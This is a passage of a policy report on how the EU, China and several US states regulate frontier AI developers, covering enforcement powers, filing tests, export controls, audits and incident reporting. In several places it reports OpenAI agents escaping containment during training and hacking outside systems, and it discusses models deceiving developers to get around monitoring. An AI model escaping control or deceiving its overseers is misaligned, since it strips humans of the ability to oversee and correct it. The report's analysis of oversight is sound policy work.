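A developer could reasonably argue that the Commission can't give itself the power to issue interim orders. The two provisions it relied on, Articles 92(6) and 101(6), authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fine proceedings, and neither mentions interim orders. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that an interim order merely does so sooner. That answer is weaker if the model has never been on the EU market, which is when an urgent order would be most useful. No court has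 decided the question.

### Who controls the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent regulator. Under Article 3(47), a reference to the Office means the Commission. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a paper for the European Parliament's research service, calls this division a hybrid model.

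Political control therefore lies with the Commission's 27 members, one from each EU country. National governments propose them, the European Parliament votes on them as a group, and the heads of state or government then appoint them for five years. The member responsible for technology is Henna Virkkunen, a former Finnish minister. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote of censure, but it can't overrule a decision about a particular model.

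The Commission employs the AI Office's staff and recruits them under the EU's civil service rules. The Commission's political leadership appoints the senior managers without a separate vote in Parliament. The AI Act gives neither the Office nor the Commission any power over appointments at AI developers, including their directors.

It is also unclear whether the Office has enough experts. Under the Omnibus, it "shall be allocated adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the annual negotiations over the EU budget. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

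### Defending a model before the Commission and the courts

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, except for other people's business secrets. Only named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, and nobody outside the Commission can see its internal documents. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

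Article 94 applies the safeguards of the EU's general law on product inspections to demands under Article 93. Officials must state their exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act (Recital 169). Companies first bring their cases to its lower court, the General Court. Judges have the most control over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. They can annul a decision to restrict a model, but they can't replace it with their own. On technical questions, judges usually look for a clear error, so a company that only offers experts who disagree with the Commission's will probably lose.

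The company might first have to prove that the Commission's request is binding, because EU courts review acts with binding legal effects and Article 93 uses only the word "request". But the Commission would find it hard to argue that the request is non-binding when it can fine a company for ignoring it.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision. A company that asks for a suspension must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable. A large developer could therefore lose months of European sales before winning its case. It would still be much better off than Anthropic was in June, because a judge could examine the Commission's evidence and ask whether the measure was proportionate. American export law rules out most of that review.

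### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's is probably the better date for when they were sent, since his firm represents providers of general-purpose models and he writes from direct experience of the requests. The Office titled them "Simple request for information", but providers must answer a request under Article 91 whatever its title.

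Mondaq describes two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their safety and security measures, use of independent evaluators, and monitoring of models after release. The second set, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab 48 instead reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The two outlets may have counted the same companies differently, and the Commission has not named the recipients.

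When a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. The remark puts some informal pressure on developers.

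No public evidence shows that the Commission has gone beyond information requests. Mätzler's account of 2 December concerns the lessons of the first requests. By then the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a demand under Article 93 or a fine under Article 101. Its strongest powers remain untested, but four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a dialogue or evaluation could be under way in private.

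### Training and internal use

OpenAI's agents broke out during training and internal tests, where the Act's reach is least certain. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On that reading, a developer in California can train a model and use it for its own research without any obligations to the Commission, as long as it doesn't offer the model in Europe.

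The Commission takes a broader view. Virkkunen said in October that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat as starting with the large first training run. Parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55 includes risks that stem from development, and a developer may have to notify the Commission about a model before finishing its training.

A company can normally use its own model for purely internal purposes without triggering the Act, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. That doesn't establish that a model running only on American servers, for American staff, is on the EU market. The exemption concerns models that a provider has built into a system it offers or puts into service, and the Act applies to a foreign company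 only if there is some such link with the EU.

The Commission has a much stronger legal basis to act once the developer sells the model in Europe. It can then ask how the company trained the model, what went wrong in testing, and whether similar failures could happen again. It therefore matters which versions of OpenAI's models were on the EU market when the agents escaped, but the Commission declined to comment on this to journalists.

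Even on the broadest reading, Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run. The Commission could demand better containment to reduce risk, or threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe. A developer that needs European customers would take that threat seriously during training, but one that wants a powerful model mainly for its own research could ignore it for a long time.

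### American trade pressure

Most frontier developers are American, and the US government has objected to European digital rules for years. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. Help Net Security expected the Commission's new AI powers to add to the tension.

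So far the Commission has not simply given way. According to etailment, it fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Google changed how it displays search results in September. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, officially because technical standards were late. Although a sceptic might see the delay as a concession, the same law kept the August 2026 start for general-purpose models and expanded the AI Office's powers.

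A fine on a search engine is an imperfect guide to what would happen with a frontier model. Google's search stayed available in Europe throughout, whereas a recall would take a tool away from European businesses and perhaps from hospitals or security agencies. The June export order showed that the US government can also cut Europeans off from American models, which gives it another way to retaliate. The commissioners who would approve a recall also belong to the body that negotiates trade with the United States. An independent regulator would be easier to shield from trade bargaining.

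The law does little to stop the Commission from quietly backing away from enforcement. Nearly all of its powers over general-purpose models are discretionary, so it can avoid a trade dispute by prolonging a dialogue or accepting a weak commitment. Developers can ask the EU courts to annul a decision that goes too far, but someone who thinks the Commission has done too little has a much harder case, because judges rarely force it to use a discretionary power. Businesses that build on a model can file a complaint about its provider, but the Act does not give them a right to have a case opened. If the Commission does open one as a result, it must hear them before closing it.

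## China's registration rules and state-held special shares

The European Commission can restrict a model after its release. Chinese officials act earlier, because a company normally needs a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens a chatbot to the public. In practice, this formally subordinates the company to the regulator on one safety decision, the public launch. But the tests for filing mainly check a model's answers for forbidden political content, discrimination and similar faults, not for dangerous abilities such as helping someone attack a power grid. Control over those abilities has so far come mostly from non-binding documents and, since October 2026, from a draft export ban.

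### From self-assessment to a filing number

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any public chatbot. A provider goes through four steps:

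1. It assesses its training data, model and safety measures against a national standard and writes a report.
2. It submits the report and other documents through the CAC's local office.
3. If the national CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
4. The provider displays the model's name and number in the product.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has a shorter route and only registers with the local office.

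On paper, a filing is a notice to an agency rather than a licence. The 2022 algorithm rules that Article 17 refers to allow a provider to file up to ten working days after launch. But separate rules from 2018 require the security assessment before launch, and in practice the CAC expects generative AI services to complete their filing before launch too. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime.

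Inspectors can make a provider explain its training data and algorithms. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. A serious breach of the content rules is enough, even without evidence that the model is dangerous. For services based abroad, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking them.

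Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing anything. The rules on lawful training data apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, so they affect some training decisions, but they don't let the CAC stop a training run because the model is becoming dangerous.

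### Pass marks for answers and refusals

Providers use *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally only a recommended standard, but it was written to support filing, so ignoring it would be risky. It names 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

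| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of media | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

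The last test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. The questions a general-purpose model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which controls the model much more closely than a list of banned words would.

The provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 risk questions and updates it monthly. Officials and outside evaluators can use the standard too. CSET, the American research centre that translated it, questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

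### 1,245 filings and no list of refusals

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added 133 services in September and October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave a total of 748 at the end of 2025, so the CAC accepted almost 500 in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. These figures don't count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, since one developer can file several services.

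The CAC's notices list only completed filings. They omit application dates and the number of applications rejected, withdrawn or pending. The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to accept complete documents, but outsiders can't check whether officials meet a similar deadline for generative AI.

Apple's case gives some indication of how long a foreign company may have to wait. A headline of 9 November 2026, linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), announced that Apple Intelligence had completed its filing for tablets and laptops, two years after Apple released these features in the United States. Apple also needed a Chinese partner, so the regulator may not be responsible for the whole delay.

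### Dangerous abilities in the written rules

A bomb recipe could fail the filing test as content that promotes terrorism or endangers someone's health. But the standard contains no test of how well a model can write malware, help make a pathogen or escape its operators' control. A model that is very good at all three could still pass if it gave acceptable answers to the provider's questions.

TC260, the committee that prepares China's cybersecurity standards, went slightly further in its earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It told providers to watch for AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for the use of AI to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The document set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence about them. Officials may just have chosen to handle them elsewhere.

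China's 2024 AI safety framework discussed loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released in September 2025. The new version warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and proposes keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. The framework isn't binding, so developers can ignore it without breaking any rule.

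In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which could turn some of these general duties into pass-or-fail tests.

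The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a new article on AI. Article 20 promises state support for AI research, data and computing power, and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. AI Safety in China concluded that the article created no new legal requirements.

The amendment raised fines for failing to protect networks. The maximum is now 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for others in grave cases, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). These sums are trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, and an order to suspend a service would be a far greater threat. China still has no general AI law, although a Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that research into one was speeding up, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the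 risk of AI escaping human control*.

### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed the country's first rules directly targeting what an AI model can do. The draft would add 40 technologies to the export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would prohibit exports of AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself.

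Frontier models would need an export licence if they met one of three conditions:

- at least two trillion parameters, or weights;
- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
- a place in the top ten of a Chinese or international ranking.

The Straits Times describes the licensing rule more narrowly, as covering large or highly ranked models trained on "important data". Colville treats such data as a separate category, so the draft may apply to more models than the newspaper suggests.

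The draft would treat deploying a covered model on servers abroad as an export, which addresses a question that American law left open when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline. But it would exempt technology already in the public domain and allow automatic licences for open-source AI. The effect on China's many open-weight developers would depend largely on how automatically those licences are granted in practice.

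The proposal already has some legal effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals under way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Ministry justified the controls partly by the need to keep AI "under human control". Still, an export rule would not stop a company from building a dangerous model or using it inside China.

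Developers began to adjust within weeks. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. The companies may have been complying in advance, but they also had their own reasons to be careful. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Z.AI had carried out security reviews of its own model in August, before the draft appeared.

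### One per cent of a subsidiary

The Chinese state can also take a board seat at a company through special management shares, which are stakes of about 1 per cent. They are the Chinese counterpart of the golden share that the American government holds in U.S. Steel. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups that bought such shares to demand at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald.

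The state holds its stake in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, not in the parent company. The subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, ran some of the group's Chinese platforms, including the video app Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao. The South China Morning Post reported that it sold a 1 per cent stake to a state-owned company in April 2021 and that Wu Shugang, a government official, joined its board. According to NDTV, the buyer belonged to a Beijing cultural investment group, the China Internet Investment Fund and a subsidiary of China National Radio. Beijing ByteDance Technology has since changed its name to Beijing Douyin Information Services.

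In January 2023, an entity under the CAC's investment fund bought 1 per cent of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told the NZ Herald that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a director named Zhou Mo. Sayari (2026), a company that analyses corporate records, notes that a mid-level CAC official has the same name, but neither account confirms that they are the same person.

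Under Chinese company law, a board decides on business and investment plans and appoints the manager, so Wu and Zhou can take part in those decisions at the subsidiaries where they are directors. One director can't normally outvote the others, so the state's influence depends more on the special rights attached to its share. The NZ Herald found that these rights were unclear in many of the deals.

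The social-media company Weibo, whose shares trade in the United States, has disclosed more about its state investor's rights. The investor bought 1 per cent of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020 and can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. According to Weibo's annual reports, the investor can also veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising. If Wu has similar rights, he can block some decisions about what Douyin shows.

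ByteDance and Alibaba both develop advanced AI models, but the state's special shares are in subsidiaries that run their media platforms. No public document shows that Wu or Zhou can veto the training or release of ByteDance's Doubao models or Alibaba's Qwen models. None of the three stakes is in a company devoted mainly to AI models, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. State funds have also invested in developers, including Z.AI, but an ordinary investment doesn't by itself give them a veto. A company registry may list a 1 per cent shareholder, but a private agreement about that shareholder's rights can remain secret.

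### Party organisations and regulatory talks

Chinese company law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up an organisation inside them, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three full Party members. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the Party organisation's task is to carry out Party policy and "guide and supervise" the firm in obeying the law, so it has no formal vote on whether to release a model.

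A company's Party committee can still have influence, particularly if its secretary is also a senior manager. After the broadcasting regulator closed one of ByteDance's apps in April 2018, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and expand its content-review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. These promises went well beyond the formal act of closing the app. But the episode concerned vulgar content, so it is weak evidence that a Party committee would delay a model's release because the model was good at hacking.

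In regulatory "talks" (*yuetan*), officials summon a company's managers to explain a problem and promise changes. These talks resemble the White House's requests to OpenAI, but have a clearer legal basis. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials call in a company's head when they find a substantial security risk, and requires the company to make the changes they demand. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and told it to explain and submit evidence. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors.

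A talk with regulators often comes before a penalty, and a company that cooperates may avoid the penalty. Managers also know that they will need the CAC to accept their next filing. A company can sue over a formal fine or suspension under China's Administrative Litigation Law, but a talk may produce no written decision to challenge. Even with a strong case, the company would be suing the CAC office that handles its next product.

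### Close direction or bargaining?

There is strong evidence that Chinese officials closely direct how AI developers handle political content. Officials specify the forbidden subjects and the acceptable failure rate, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Chinese regulators removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content in three months, according to 24.KG's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

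According to the same report, Beijing tries not to press the AI industry too hard because it wants to compete with the United States. The government also softened the Interim Measures before adopting them. A draft from April 2023 would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires effective measures to improve it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft the 2025 standard that their services have to meet. Companies often contribute technical knowledge to such standards, but helping to draft this one also gave the five companies a chance to argue for tests they could pass.

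Local governments have an interest in getting filings accepted. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports more than 200 registered models, 30 per cent of the national total. An office that handles the city's filings may be tempted to help a local company rather than examine it sceptically. This is only a motive, and the national CAC still has to accept the filing.

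Both pictures can be true if officials insist on political control but bargain over most other things. Outsiders can't test this properly without seeing failed applications, test results, records of talks and the instructions given to state-appointed directors. If a developer quietly drops a model after a meeting with the CAC, the public may never learn the model existed.

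## American state laws that enforce developers' own safety rules

California, New York and Illinois each require large AI developers to write and publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for a fine if a company breaks its own framework. Developers therefore write the rules they must follow, whereas in China officials write the test that a chatbot has to pass. The states' oversight is binding, but no official approves the framework or the release of a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

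| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for publishing a changed framework, with reasons | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
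| Annual outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Whistleblower rules | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Ten subjects and no safety standard

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the number at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

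Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The developer must also describe how it reviews those precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. SB 53 therefore clearly covers internal use, whereas it is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act does.

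But a company only has to describe its approach. Officials cannot reject a threshold as too high, and a company can comply with a framework that promises a meeting instead of a pause.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes hacking in which a human closely directs the model, which seems to be much of what worried federal officials about Fable 5.

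When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

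SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties too, but the section on fines applies only to large ones.

### Which incidents count

A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

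- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind doesn't require actual harm, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's runaway agents hacked outside systems in summer 2026 but, as far as is known, injured no one. Whether OpenAI had to report the hacks therefore depends on whether the agents had deceived the company or merely found a gap in its network, and on how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

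The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, while the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May was enough for a reasonable belief, the New York and Illinois wording would have required a report about two months before the company understood what had happened.

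Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year from 2027.

### The ban New York dropped

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers, signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and signed an amendment containing the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

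The amendment, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier text, including the ban, and replaced it with duties very close to California's. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

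The ban would have let New York's attorney general argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. Under the final text, the attorney general has to show that the company broke its framework, failed to publish or report required information, or misled people. Developers had a fair complaint about the ban, because the word "unreasonable" gave them little advance guidance and judges would have had to settle technical questions on which experts disagree. Still, it was the only rule in any of the three laws that would have set a limit on risk that companies could not choose themselves.

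New York goes further than California in one respect. It is setting up an office, funded by the large developers, in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting duties. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Neither law expressly lets officials reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous, as a licensing law might. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

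### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third state with a law that enforces developers' own safety rules and the first to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has met its duties on its safety framework, transparency reports and statements about risk.

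Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and can forbid taking notes or making copies.

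The auditor's report describes any material departures from the law and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact it on the usual grounds, so officials may have to sue before they see a passage that would help them prove a breach.

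The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and doesn't have to decide whether that framework is good enough. A company that carefully follows a lax framework should therefore pass.

There is also a shortage of people to do the work. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

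### SB 813 and Dean Ball's private regulators

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about the auditors. One of them, SB 813, began as a more ambitious plan, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House. The paper proposed that government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that volunteered. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Government could withdraw a private body's licence if it became lax.

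The early versions of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, had much the same design. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified models and withdrawn certification from any that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill's official source was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), but its central bargain was the one Ball described.

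The legislature removed that bargain. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that meets the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive.

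Plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to dislike the earlier version's legal protection for certified developers, because a lenient certifier could have made it harder for victims to win lawsuits. But that protection was also the main reason for a developer to volunteer for certification. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, still called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. For now, it mainly creates a list of approved examiners that no developer has to use.

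### Who chooses, pays and removes the auditor

The second California bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before auditing the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53 requires a framework, so an outside auditor checking whether a company follows its framework would probably have to register.

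| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | the developer | the developer, if it wants one | the developer |
| Who pays? | the developer | the developer may pay, at market rates | the developer may pay reasonable fees |
| Does the state approve the auditor? | no | yes, by designation | the auditor must register |
| Can the state remove the auditor? | no | yes, by suspending or ending the designation | yes, by removing it from the registry |

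An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The laws address the most direct incentives for leniency. SB 315 and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, and SB 315 also forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. Under AB 1405, auditors can't examine their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or use anyone who had a major role in the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law allows them to take one as soon as they finish.

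A developer in Illinois can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The state can't dismiss a bad auditor, but its attorney general can challenge the choice indirectly by suing the developer for failing to get an independent audit.

California's registration mostly requires disclosure. Auditors describe their methods and qualifications but don't have to pass a state examination. The agency can remove an auditor for a violation after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about these accountants.

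Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since listed companies pay the firms that check their accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline those firms. Neither Illinois nor California requires its officials to inspect AI auditors routinely, so officials may learn of a careless audit only after a complaint or an accident.

### Weakening a framework a week before release

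Suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside testers will check its safeguards before it releases any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. On 1 March 2028 the company deletes that promise, and on 8 March it releases such a model without the tests.

In California, the company has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until three weeks after the release. But the transparency report is due on 8 March and must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, so a careful reader would notice that they were absent.

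SB 53 doesn't specify which version of the framework binds the company between the change and its publication. The attorney general could argue that the published promise still bound the company on 8 March. The company would reply that a 30-day period for publishing a change makes sense only if the change can take effect first. The company could avoid this dispute by publishing the new text on 1 March. If it then followed the new version and described it honestly, there would be no breach to fine. The attorney general can't reject the company's justification for the change on the grounds that it is weak.

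New York's attorney general would be in the same position, though the maximum fine for repeat violations would be higher. In Illinois, the annual auditor would look at the episode later. If the auditor reported in December 2028, the public might not see the findings until January 2029, ten months after the release. The auditor would have no breach to report if the company had met the deadlines and followed the new text.

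A safety employee could act before 8 March. In California and Illinois, staff responsible for critical safety risks can warn the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law, and the company may not retaliate. But none of the three laws authorises the attorney general to order the company to hold the model back. The attorneys general of California and New York can seek injunctions against unlawful business practices under older, general statutes. They would need to show that the company had broken a rule, and openly deleting the promise does not break one.

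If the company had left the promise in its framework but skipped the tests, all three states could sue. The fines for a first violation would total at most $3 million. The smallest company these fines cover, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in that much in a little over two days.

Whether a state can act on such a breach also depends on the date. In December 2026, only California can. During 2027, New York can too, but Illinois's framework duty will not yet have begun.

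### An early dispute over OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI's own framework promised these safeguards for such models. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the promise applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. Fortune reported the dispute, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

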